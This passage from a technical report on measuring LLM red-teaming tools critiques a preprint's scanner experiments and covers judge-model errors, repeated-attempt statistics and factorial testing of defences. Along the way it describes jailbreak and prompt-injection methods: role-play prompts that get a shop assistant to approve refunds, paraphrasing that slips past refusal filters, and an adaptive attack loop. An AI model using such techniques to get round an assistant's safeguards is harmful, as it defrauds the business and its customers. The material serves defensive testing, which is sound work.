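| Canary match | Whether a planted marker appears | The reply repeats a marker that the probe itself contained | The assistant leaks the marked text as a paraphrase or in an encoding |
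| Status code | Whether the server accepted the request | A polite refusal arrives with code 200 | The application issues the refund, then crashes and returns code 500 |
| Judging model | What the reply means, according to a second model | The reply sounds dangerous but contains nothing useful | The reply contains both a refusal and the forbidden answer |

A text pattern can match signs of success or signs of refusal. Matching refusals is riskier, because a model can refuse in many ways and the tool records a success whenever it misses a refusal. The logic is also easy to get backwards. A sample probe in Maiorano's preprint lists "cannot help with that" as its "expected bypass signal", although the phrase is a refusal. This is presumably an error in the documentation, since the engine reported jailbreaks on the undefended server, which never refuses.

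Where possible, the evidence should come from something the target can't write itself. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, found that verdicts based on a tester's secret marker, a callback to the tester's server or a second check of stored data were more reliable than verdicts based on the target's own text. For refunds, this evidence is the fake payment company's record. Patterns and judging models are more useful when the text itself is harmful, as when an assistant explains how to make drugs.

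### Three errors in one experiment

Maiorano's second experiment sent 60 attack prompts and 300 paraphrases of them to each server's chat endpoint and measured the block rate. The software counted a request as blocked if the reply contained a refusal phrase or had status code 403 or 429. An internal audit found two bugs in early drafts, and both made the defences look better than they were.

The first bug caused ordinary replies to be counted as refusals. The software looked for "I'm sorry", but the fully defended server is a script that answers every prompt that gets past its filter with "Thank you for your question. I'm sorry". The corrected version looks for "cannot help with that", which appears only in the server's real refusals.

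That repair works because the author also wrote the server's replies. It is less convincing for the experiment's fifth target, which put Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter. If Gemini received a malicious prompt and answered "I can't assist with this request", the software would find neither the phrase nor an error code, and would record that nothing blocked the attack. Maiorano concludes that Gemini's safety training added no measurable blocking beyond the filter, but the verdict rule could have produced that result even if Gemini had refused often. Maiorano promises in the preprint to release the logged replies, which would let readers check how often Gemini refused.

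The second bug came from sending requests too fast. Two of the servers allow five requests a second from each address, but the software sent all 360 in close succession. After the first five, the servers began returning code 429, which the software counted as a block, so the block rates for both servers were 98–100%.

Maiorano then added a pause of 300 milliseconds between requests, which kept the rate below about 3.3 a second. The block rate for the original prompts fell to 0% on the server with only budget controls and to 10% on the fully defended server. The 10% was 6 prompts out of 60, the same as on the server with only a refusal filter. (One table's caption still describes the old figures, and says that the rate limit dominates the results.)

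A 429 code means that a rate limit stopped the request. It doesn't show how the application would treat the prompt, and an attacker can get past the limit by waiting. A tool should therefore record such requests as untested and send them again more slowly. The same limit cut off some attacks in the main experiment, which makes it harder to tell which defence stopped them.

The third error inflated the number of findings and accounts for most of the 37 conventional ones left on the fully defended server. A conventional injection detector checks whether the response contains its test input, so it flagged the servers' refusal messages for quoting that input, even though it is normal for a chatbot to quote a request while declining it.

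The preprint also reports a precision of 1.00 (the share of reported successes that are real) and a recall of 0.75 (the share of real successes that the tool reports). Maiorano calculated these figures by comparing results for five risks on four servers, 20 cases in all, with predictions made before the experiment, not by checking individual replies. The engine reported findings in nine of the twelve cases where Maiorano expected them and in none of the other eight. The calculation excludes the conventional findings, and therefore the false alarms about reflected text. The figures don't estimate how often the engine would be right about a real model's replies.

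### How often scanners get it wrong

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models and checked the scanners' verdicts by labelling more than 1,000 replies by hand. All four tools made errors. At worst, garak had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

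Some of the mistakes were simple. One text rule counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had written that it was willing to produce unethical content. Another matched only a name followed by a colon, so it missed the attack when the model left the colon out. A judging model marked an attack as failed because the reply contained a refusal, even though the forbidden advice came after it.

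The tools have changed since 2024, so those error rates are mainly of historical interest. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, Fujitsu, examined a newer version of garak. It kept the attacks and the models' replies fixed and changed only the method of judging the replies. It compared garak's default methods, which are mostly text rules, with verdicts from the model Grok 4.1 across 25 attack categories, three target models and about 23,000 replies. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six.

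A third model, GPT-5.2, then supplied reference verdicts. By that standard, the default methods were right 72% of the time and Grok 89%, but the difference depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| garak category | Default method correct | Grok 4.1 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Terminal escape codes | 89.3% | 89.0% |
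| Replay of memorised text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Antivirus and spam test strings | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The rules did well where success means producing a particular string, and badly where judging the reply requires understanding it, so it makes sense to use both rules and a model. Replacing 17 of garak's default methods with Grok gave slightly better accuracy than replacing all of them (89.9% against 89.3%). Using Grok for everything added $5.25 to the cost of a scan, which is unlikely to deter many companies.

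The 89% is uncertain because the reference verdicts came from another language model, GPT-5.2, which may share some of Grok's mistakes. The first author labelled 200 replies as a check and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In most of the disagreements, GPT-5.2 counted an attack as successful and the author did not.

Erez and colleagues also report that an attack success rate can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. They calculate this range by adding the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed to the reported rate, and subtracting it from that rate. If the two disagreed on a third of the replies, a reported rate of 50% would become a range of about 17% to 83%. This is a worst case because it assumes that every error goes in the same direction, when errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

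### Judging models under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results for judging models. It collected human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks and compared them with the verdicts of four judges that researchers commonly use for safety tests. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

The title overstates the problem for an ordinary scan. The labellers saw only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. Refusals are common and relatively easy to judge, so including them would have raised the scores. Still, the flagged replies are the ones that end up in a report. By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, so about 78% of the first judge's flags were false alarms. (The text attaches the two percentages to the wrong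 counts, but its description of the scores fits the counts.)

False alarms are especially troublesome when a tool makes many attempts and reports a success if any one of them works. The attack known as Best-of-N does this with small random changes to a prompt, and the study allowed it up to 10,000 attempts per request. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

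$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack but was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. A BAS tool that sends each probe 100 times can make the same mistake. A person should read the replies behind the reported successes, or at least a sample of them.

Adding judges does not reliably fix the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Choosing a different judge may also just replace one kind of error with another. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of multi-message jailbreak tests, Meta's Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini had a much lower false positive rate but agreed less with human labellers.

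A judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, ran the judge ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts agreed. This lowered reported success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

Some of that fall may have come from discarding real successes. If a judge recognises a harmful reply 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recognise the same reply ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. A majority vote would also deal with random variation, but would discard fewer real successes.

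The verdicts depend a lot on the judge's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the ten verdicts always matched. The effect of raising it is less clear. The paper's introduction says that a higher temperature inflates single-verdict success rates by up to 54 points, but its results describe a fall of 15 to 54 points. Some of its tests also used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the rate by ten points. Setting the judge's temperature to zero is still sensible because it makes the verdicts repeatable, but a judge that misreads a reply will then misread it every time.

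Monteuuis and colleagues also propose keeping only jailbreaks that work on every attempt. That is useful for finding dependable attacks, but it's the wrong standard for a security test, because the attacker still gets £80 if the shop's assistant approves the refund only once in ten attempts.

### How errors change a success rate

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of attacks really succeed. The judge correctly recognises a share $T$ of the successes and wrongly flags a share $F$ of the failures. The tool will report, on average, a success rate of

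$$R=T\alpha+F(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. In their example, half of the attacks succeed against each system and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The tool nevertheless reports success rates of 60% and 46%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

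| | System B | System A |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successes that the judge recognises | 90% | 76% |
| Failures that the judge wrongly flags | 30% | 16% |
| Reported success rate | 60% | 46% |

A judge might behave this way if one system refuses in an unusual style, or if the shop changes its model. If the new model's refusals are longer and more sympathetic, the reported rate may change even though the application is just as secure.

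If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{R-F}{T-F}.$$

This gives 50% for both systems. To estimate $T$ and $F$, the team has to label a sample of replies by hand. The sample should include replies that the judge marked as failures, because otherwise the team can't tell how many successes the judge missed. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method.

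False positives matter most in a well-defended application. Suppose only 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge correctly flags 90% of the successful attacks but wrongly flags 5% of the failed ones. The reported success rate will be 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the reported successes will be false.

A simple control can catch the worst verdict rules before a run. The tester gives the rule a harmless reply and a known successful one, and checks that the rule marks only the second as a success. Fujiyama and Shamim examined 12,203 checks from public scanner templates and found that 121 reported a success on a harmless placeholder.

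### Many tries and clean results

Even if every verdict is correct, the result depends on the number of tries. If an attack has a 2% chance of success on each try, 100 tries have about an 87% chance of finding the weakness, by the earlier formula $1-(1-p)^k$.

Published comparisons sometimes don't account for how many tries each attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 tries per request, and the older one had one. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

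They also took 160 prompts from another study and sent each one 50 times, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The original study had reported 31% with one try per prompt, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of the jailbreaks may have come from trying repeatedly. (Some of the prompts weren't harmful in the first place. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps.)

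The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can show. The $3/n$ rule given earlier for misinformation tests works here too, but it is only an approximation. After $n$ independent failures, the exact upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is the rate at which a run of $n$ failures would happen only 5% of the time. The table also shows what such a rate would mean for an attacker with 100 tries:

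| Tries without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

Twenty tries without a successful attack are therefore weak evidence of safety, and even after 300, a patient attacker might still succeed. A team could reasonably run more tries of the attacks that would do the most damage.

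### When tries aren't independent

These formulas assume that each try has the same chance of success and doesn't affect the others. This is often untrue in practice, for several reasons:

- The application may store an answer and return it again when it receives the same prompt. A hundred tries then contain one real answer and 99 copies.
- A model at temperature zero usually repeats itself too, although Monteuuis and colleagues found that some models still vary slightly.
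- If all the tries happen in one conversation, the model can see its earlier refusals, which may make it more likely to refuse again.
- A rate limit or a suspended account can cause every later try to fail at once.
- The provider may change the model halfway through the run.

Maiorano's scripted servers are an extreme case. The ten identical runs show that the software works consistently, but they add no evidence about other attacks. Only the choice of probes involves sampling. In the second experiment, for example, the refusal filter blocked none of the ten original prompts about excessive agency, and the preprint gives a 95% interval of 0% to 28% for the block rate. Sending the same ten prompts again would not narrow this interval, which describes how the filter might treat other prompts of the same kind, assuming the ten are typical of them.

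The average success rate can also hide large differences between prompts. Suppose a tool sends 100 different prompts once each, and two succeed. Every prompt might have a 2% chance of success, in which case sending each one 100 times would produce at least one success for about 87 of them. Or two prompts might always work and the other 98 never, in which case more tries would still find only those two. The tool has to send each prompt more than once to distinguish these cases.

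Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they changed the target model's temperature. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more prompts had a small chance of working instead of almost none. Monteuuis and colleagues suggest that researchers needn't report the target's temperature, because it didn't change how attacks ranked in their tests. But leaving it out seems unwise for a tester who plans many tries.

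### What a report has to state

A reader can't interpret "2% of attacks succeeded" without knowing how the tester produced the number. For the shop's refund test, a useful report might include these details:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Tries | 40 templates with 50 tries each, every try in a new conversation, and separate results for each template |
| Pacing | Two requests a second from one address, with rate-limited requests sent again later |
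| Model version | The provider's full name for the model, the dates of the run, and the version of the shop's system prompt |
| Settings | Temperature, maximum answer length, active filters, and whether the application stores answers |
| Verdict rule | A success means that the fake payment company recorded a refund |

If the verdict comes from a judging model, the report should also give that model's version, instructions, temperature and error rates on a hand-labelled sample. If it comes from a text pattern, the report should print the pattern. A reader who saw the pattern and knew the script's ordinary reply could have quickly spotted the "I'm sorry" error.

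The report should also define the success rate. In the example, 40 successes in 2,000 tries is a rate of 2%. But if each success came from a different template, every template worked at least once, and a vendor could report the same run as a 100% success rate. Both figures are correct, so a buyer comparing two products needs to know which one each vendor uses.

The team should keep every reply with its status code and the time of the request. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the data that other researchers had logged wasn't detailed enough to reanalyse. If a verdict rule turns out to be bad, the team can correct it and judge the saved replies again without paying for new ones. The team does have to resend any requests that the rate limit rejected, because the model never answered them.

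## Which defence a test result gives evidence about

Suppose a simulation run against the shop's assistant produces 40 findings in March. In April the developers add a refusal filter, a rate limit and a login on the tool list, and the next run produces none. They can't tell from these results which change helped. The filter alone may have stopped the attacks, in which case removing it later because it annoys customers would bring the problem back. Or the rate limit may have cut off the simulation, leaving the weaknesses in place.

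Maiorano designed the preprint's main experiment to separate the effects of different defences, which a single coverage score hides.

### Four servers and three predictions

The experiment compares four scripted servers with different defences:

| Server | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Login on the tool list | Scrubber for credentials and personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | No | No | No | No |
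| Filter only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Budget only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fully defended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three budget controls described earlier are a cap on answer length, a list of permitted models, and a limit of five requests a second from each IP address.

Maiorano fixed three predictions before seeing any results:

- The total number of LLM findings would fall at each step from the undefended server to filter only, then budget only, then fully defended.
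- The fully defended server would have no LLM findings.
- The filter and the budget controls would complement each other. The filter would remove findings of jailbreaks and system prompt leakage but not of unbounded consumption. The budget controls would remove unbounded consumption but not jailbreaks.

The engine then ran the 17 probes ten times against each server. All ten runs gave the same counts:

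| Category | Probes | Undefended | Filter only | Budget only | Fully defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Maiorano counts the first two predictions as supported and the last as partly supported. The totals fall steadily from 40 to 25 to 6 to 0 only because of the order in which the servers are listed. The two middle servers are alternatives, and listing the budget-only server before the other would give 40, 6, 25 and 0. The drop from 25 to 6 also doesn't show the effect of adding budget controls to a filter, because the budget-only server has no filter.

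### Why all ten runs agreed

The scripted servers always answer a given request the same way. The engine's only random choice is which expensive model to name in its request, and the servers treat every name on the engine's list alike. There was therefore no reason for the 40 runs to give different results.

Maiorano had planned to give a 95% confidence interval for each count by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from the observed results to see how much their average varies. Ten runs that all produced 12 findings average 12 in every draw, so every interval had zero width, and Maiorano reported the plain counts instead. An error in the test would also have recurred in all ten runs, so their agreement doesn't show that the test was correct.

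A real model can respond differently to the same prompt, even when it is set to choose the likeliest next word at every step. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that about 6.3% of responses changed when 700 prompts were sent to a model a second time with this setting. When two words were almost tied, small differences in how the computer grouped the requests could determine which one the model chose. On a real application, a difference of one or two findings between two sets of defences could easily be due to chance.

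### The zeros on the budget-only server

According to the preprint's abstract, budget controls removed all findings of unbounded consumption and sensitive information disclosure. But the server with only budget controls had no findings in four of the five categories, including jailbreaks and system prompt leakage. This contradicts the prediction that budget controls would not affect jailbreaks. The controls are also unlikely to have stopped the jailbreaks, because neither a cap on answer length nor a list of permitted models can detect a role-play prompt.

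Maiorano explains the zeros later in the preprint. Because the probes share a session and an IP address, one probe's burst can use up the rate limit for the next. A jailbreak that arrives just after a burst gets code 429 and appears to have failed, although no defence examined it.

The zeros depend on how fast the test sends requests. When Maiorano sent them more slowly in a separate experiment, the same budget-only server blocked none of 60 chat prompts, including 20 jailbreaks, 12 attempts to obtain sensitive data and eight attempts to extract the system prompt. That experiment didn't use the original 17 probes, and it measured refusals instead of findings. Still, the server has no control that responds to a prompt's meaning, so a slower run of the main experiment would presumably have found the leaks.

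Maiorano recognises part of this problem and warns that a company that later raises its rate limit for heavy users could unknowingly bring back an unrelated disclosure risk. The conclusion still repeats that budget controls close information disclosure. By the same reasoning, budget controls would also close jailbreaks and prompt leakage, but Maiorano credits the filter with closing those. Maiorano also describes a company with only a refusal filter as "coincidentally covered" against disclosure, but the filter-only server had all nine disclosure findings.

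The explanation also doesn't account for the categories that still produced findings. According to the preprint, the server rejects every request after the first five in a burst, regardless of category. But the probes for excessive agency still produced all six of their findings on the budget-only server. The fully defended server has the same rate limit, and the conventional web attacks produced 37 findings there, compared with 38 on the undefended server. The limit may not apply to every address, or some agents may send requests more slowly. Either way, the pattern of zeros may partly reflect the order in which the engine sent its probes.

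Security assessors call this kind of problem "scan interference". A protective system blocks or alters a scanner's traffic, and the scan fails (Coalfire, *Scan Interference*, 2019). Coalfire recommends letting the scanner through without interruption. That works for probes that test the model, but the team then has to test the rate limit separately.

PyRIT has had a related problem. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of LLM-driven penetration testing, cites a bug report about scoring code that treated blocked or failed requests as unsuccessful attacks. According to the bug report's title, this undercounts jailbreaks.

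### What the other zeros show

The comparison between the undefended and filter-only servers is sound because only the filter changed and neither server has a rate limit. Findings disappeared in two categories and stayed the same in the other three, so the filter must have caused the drop.

Maiorano wrote both the filter and the probes, so these results don't show how well the filter would do on other attacks. Even the Base64 and leetspeak prompts, which should hide forbidden phrases, produced no findings on the filter-only server. Presumably the filter matches something else in the wording of those prompts, unless they produced no findings on the undefended server either. On the larger set of 60 prompts, the filter blocked only four of the 20 jailbreaks.

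For unbounded consumption, the experiment switched on a rate limit, a cap on answer length and a list of permitted models at the same time. The ten findings disappeared, but the rate limit alone could have blocked the requests for a very long answer and an expensive model, as well as the burst of requests. The counts therefore don't show that the cap or the list worked.

The fully defended server adds both a login and a scrubber. Maiorano credits the full set of defences with fixing excessive agency, but the login alone probably removed all six findings.

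The table gives no evidence about the scrubber, because it could have looked the same if the scrubber had been broken. The nine disclosure findings had already disappeared on the budget-only server, which has no scrubber, and on the fully defended server the rate limit acts first.

### Precision and recall against a prediction

The rate limit also explains the preprint's recall of 0.75. Both this figure and the precision of 1.00 measure agreement between the engine's results and Maiorano's predictions. The three misses are jailbreaks, disclosure and prompt leakage on the budget-only server. Maiorano argues that these were not engine errors, because the rate limit had stopped the attacks before they could work. That is fair, but it means the recall figure measures how well Maiorano predicted the effect of the rate limit. With better predictions, the same results would have given a recall of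 1.00.

The calculation also treats one finding in a category the same as twelve. An engine that missed eight of the nine disclosure findings on the undefended server would have received the same score. Maiorano suggests that security managers should care about the precision figure because it shows that the scanner reports only real exposures, but the figure covers only the four scripted servers.

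Maiorano is the preprint's only author, but other researchers can check some of the work using the public replication package. It contains the servers, probes, saved results, analysis scripts and a file that links each number in the results to its source. Maiorano estimates that a scanner of about 200 lines of code would be enough to repeat the slower chat experiment. Repeating the main experiment exactly requires the proprietary engine, which Maiorano offers to reviewers on request.

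Fixing the probes in advance also makes it hard to adjust them to suit the results, but it can't prevent flaws in how the engine sends them.

### A test that separates the controls

The shop could avoid most of these problems with a more careful procedure, preferably on a replica where the developers can switch controls off safely:

1. Start each probe in a new session, and wait for the rate limit to reset before sending it.
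2. Send an ordinary question about kettles just before and just after each probe. If the server rejects either question with code 429, record the probe as untested and send it again.
3. Test the rate limit with its own burst of requests, after the other probes have finished.
4. Switch on one control at a time and compare each version with the undefended application.
5. Test the controls in combination.

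Researchers also use ablation, which means removing one component from a complete system to see what changes. Ablation shows whether the application still needs a control, while testing that control alone shows whether it is enough by itself. A scrubber might stop every leak when tested alone but make no difference in the complete application, because another control stops the same attacks first. With six controls, a team could test 14 versions: one with no controls, one with all six, six with a single control, and six with one control missing.

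### Four conditions for two controls

To see how two controls work together, a team needs all four combinations: neither, each one alone, and both. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes Meta's open-source guardrails for AI agents, reports a test of this kind. PromptGuard is a small classifier that looks for jailbreak wording in what the agent reads. AlignmentCheck uses a larger model to judge whether the agent's actions still serve the user's request. The test applied them to saved records of ten models doing tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some tool results contain injected instructions:

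| PromptGuard | AlignmentCheck | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| On | Off | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| Off | On | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| On | On | 1.75% | 42.68% |

In the table, PromptGuard lowers the attack success rate by 10.1 percentage points by itself, but by only 1.1 points when added to AlignmentCheck, because AlignmentCheck had already caught most of the same attacks. If Meta had tested only the configurations in the first and last rows, the results would not have shown how much either scanner contributed.

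The four rows also show how far the scanners' failures overlap. Of the attacks that succeeded without any scanner, PromptGuard missed 43% and AlignmentCheck missed 16%. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the standard formula for the chance that two defences both miss the same attack:

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses were independent, both scanners would miss about 7% of these attacks, and the overall success rate would be 1.2%. They actually missed about 10%, which gives a correlation of roughly 0.16. Attacks that got past one scanner were therefore somewhat more likely to get past the other, but the second scanner was still useful.

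The scanners read the same saved records, so differences between the rows can't come from a model answering differently by chance. But the test counts an attack as stopped whenever a scanner would have flagged it, without running the agent again. It also uses only one style of injected instruction.

### Why the number of tests doubles

Each new control doubles the number of versions, because it can be on or off in every version the team already has. With $k$ controls there are $2^k$ combinations, and testing all of them is called a full factorial design. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, note that the two versions of a variable can be its presence and absence. Three controls need eight runs. Five need 32, or 64 if the team runs each combination twice, as Rocke (2025) points out in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*.

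Maiorano gives this growth as a reason for leaving a full factorial design to later work. But if the filter and the budget controls count as two defences, the experiment already has three of the four conditions such a design needs, and lacks only a server with both defences and nothing else. Even treating all six controls separately would have required only 64 servers. The scripted servers always give the same replies, so one run each would have been enough. At ninety seconds a run, the engine could have tested them all in 96 minutes, plus some time for slower requests.

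The full design takes longer to run with a real model. Sending 17 probes 50 times each to 64 versions takes 54,400 requests, or about seven and a half hours at two a second. But each control is present in half the versions and absent from the rest, so every request contributes to the estimates for all six controls.

Box and Hunter's paper is about running only a fraction of the combinations. With three controls, a team can choose four of the eight versions so that each control is on in half of them, but it then can't tell the effect of one control from the joint effect of the other two. This is a serious drawback when controls interfere with each other, as the rate limit and the scrubber probably did in Maiorano's experiment. The shop might do better to run every combination of the few controls that act on the same requests, and test the rest separately.

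### The model and the order of the controls

The same defences can also have different effects with different models. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that operate simulated control rooms, switched a set of guardrails on and off while holding everything else fixed. With GPT-5.4 mini, the guardrails lowered the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points in one configuration and 11.1 in another, but they raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5.

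*NRT-Bench* suggests that the guardrails recognise structured output, such as a formal request for an action, and that more of Claude's harmful output was ordinary prose. This could explain why the guardrails did little to protect Claude, but not why attacks succeeded more often with them on. Whatever the cause, an organisation that changes its model can't assume that its earlier test results still apply.

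The attack can also be one of the factors. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) sets out a test of labels on messages between AI agents, in which each message has a strong or weak label and an original or forged header. Comparing the four combinations can show whether a stronger label makes the model refuse more often and whether a forged header cancels that benefit, which a test with only original headers would miss.

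Testing controls in different on-and-off combinations still doesn't show the effect of their order. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards together and note that reordering them would make a different system, because some change the text that later ones receive. Their separate measurements of each safeguard implied that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. The shop should therefore test the full set in the order it will use, and include plenty of ordinary questions about kettles.

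## What happens when the attacker rewords or adapts the attack

With Maiorano's refusal filter in place, a fixed set of probes no longer produced any jailbreak findings. But an attacker who gets a refusal will usually try something else, so the filter also has to stop later attempts.

Suppose a probe asks the shop's assistant to play a manager with no rules and approve an £80 refund. A tool that *replays* attacks sends the same message every night. A tool that *rewords* them sends several prewritten versions, perhaps with a ship's captain in place of the manager. A tool that *adapts* uses each reply to write the next message. If the assistant answers that a colleague has to approve refunds above £50, the next message might claim that a colleague has already approved this one.

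A tester adapts when it uses the assistant's earlier responses to choose what to send next. A script that sends four fixed messages in a row doesn't adapt, so it will fail if the assistant asks for an order number that the script doesn't supply. An adaptive tester can start a new conversation for each attempt and use what it learned from failed attempts.

### Maiorano's rewording test

Maiorano's second experiment used 60 attack templates from five OWASP categories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each, 300 in all, following instructions to keep the attack's aim, change the wording and avoid the original's trigger words. Maiorano finalized the paraphrases before measuring anything, so the experiment tested rewording, not adaptation.

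The filter-only server gave these results:

| Category | Originals blocked (95% interval) | Paraphrases blocked (95% interval) | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20, or 20% (8–42%) | 5 of 100, or 5% (2–11%) | 0.04 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8, or 25% (7–59%) | 0 of 40, or 0% (0–9%) | 0.02 |
| All five categories | 6 of 60, or 10% (5–20%) | 5 of 300, or 2% (1–4%) | 0.004 |

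The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if rewording had no effect. In the other three categories, the filter blocked none of the attacks, original or reworded.

The filter was weak even before the rewording. The drop is unsurprising because the filter looks for particular phrases and the paraphrasing model had instructions to avoid them. Maiorano calls the drop a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, but block rates of 5% and 0% can't fall much further.

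Maiorano concludes that passing a fixed test with such a filter shows only that a company covers certain wordings, not the behaviour behind them. That seems right, whatever the exact size of the drop.

### Sixty templates, not 360 prompts

The filter is a fixed set of patterns, so it certainly missed these paraphrases. The p-values matter only for claims about other attacks, and there they are probably too low because, like the confidence intervals, they assume that paraphrases of the same template are independent.

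A fairer calculation gives each template one score, which is 1 if the filter blocked the original and 0 if it didn't, minus the share of paraphrases it blocked. For prompt leakage, the score is 1 for two templates and 0 for the other six. A t-test on these eight scores gives a p-value of about 0.17 instead of 0.02. For jailbreaks, the p-value is between 0.04 and 0.19, depending on which templates the five blocked paraphrases came from. For all 60 templates together, it is between 0.01 and 0.06. The t-test is only approximate with so few blocked prompts, but it suggests that the drop in each category is much less certain than the reported p-values imply.

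Some paraphrases may also have lost their harmful aim, in which case the filter had no reason to block them. Maiorano checked 15 of the 300 by hand, and argues that the p-values for both categories would stay below 0.05 unless more than about 70% of the paraphrases had become harmless. The preprint's own counts don't support this. If ten of the 95 jailbreak paraphrases that got past the filter were harmless, leaving them out would raise the reported p-value from 0.04 to 0.055. The hand check can't rule that out, because even if all 15 were real attacks, up to 18% of the full set could plausibly be harmless.

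### No drop from zero

The test results don't support the claim in the preprint's abstract that a budget control resists rewording. The server with only budget controls blocked none of the 60 originals and none of the 300 paraphrases, so its block rate could not fall. The undefended server also blocked none of them, so an unchanged rate of zero is not evidence of resistance. Maiorano acknowledges in the results that there was nothing to observe here, but still credits budget controls with a "mutation-resistant contribution" in the conclusion.

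The claim may well be true, since a cap on answer length works the same way however the customer phrases the question. To test it, Maiorano would need to start with requests that the controls stop, reword them, and measure tokens or money instead of refusals. The test should also change more than the wording, because an attacker who wants to run up a bill might send requests more slowly or choose a task that takes many passes through the model.

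### Whether Gemini refused anything

The experiment's fifth target was Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full set of defences. Its block rates matched those of the filter-only server in every category. The filter runs before the model, so Gemini presumably received the 54 originals and 295 paraphrases that weren't blocked. The software recorded no refusals for those 349 prompts.

Maiorano explicitly avoids concluding from this that safety training is weak in general. Even the narrower conclusion that safety training added no measurable protection beyond the filter is doubtful, because the verdict rule described earlier would probably have missed refusals in Gemini's own words.

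An earlier run gives some reason to suspect that it did. On a sample of 25 templates, Gemini seemed to block more originals than the filter did. Maiorano attributes this to sampling noise. But if those 25 templates were among the 60 in the full test, that test should have found the same refusals, unless Gemini's answers changed. Some could change at a temperature of 0.7, though it would be odd for every extra refusal to disappear. The earlier run may instead have used the old verdict rule, which looked for "I'm sorry", a phrase that real models often use when they refuse. It may also have counted requests that the rate limit rejected as blocked. Maiorano doesn't say which rule or request speed that run used.

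The promised logs could settle the question, and one person could read all 349 replies in a day or two. That person should also record whether each attack achieved its aim, since an attack can fail without a refusal, for example when the model gives a harmless answer. Maiorano also suggests running Gemini without the filter, which would show how it handles the 11 prompts the filter caught.

### How an adaptive tester works

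Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a loop that most adaptive attacks share, whether a program or a person carries them out. For the shop, it might look like this:

1. The tester sets a goal, such as a refund on an order that belongs to another invented customer.
2. An attacking model writes a message, and the tool sends it to the assistant.
3. The tool scores the result.
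4. The attacking model receives some of the earlier attempts, with their replies and scores, and writes a new message.
5. The tool repeats steps 2 to 4 until an attack succeeds or it reaches a limit on attempts, time or money.

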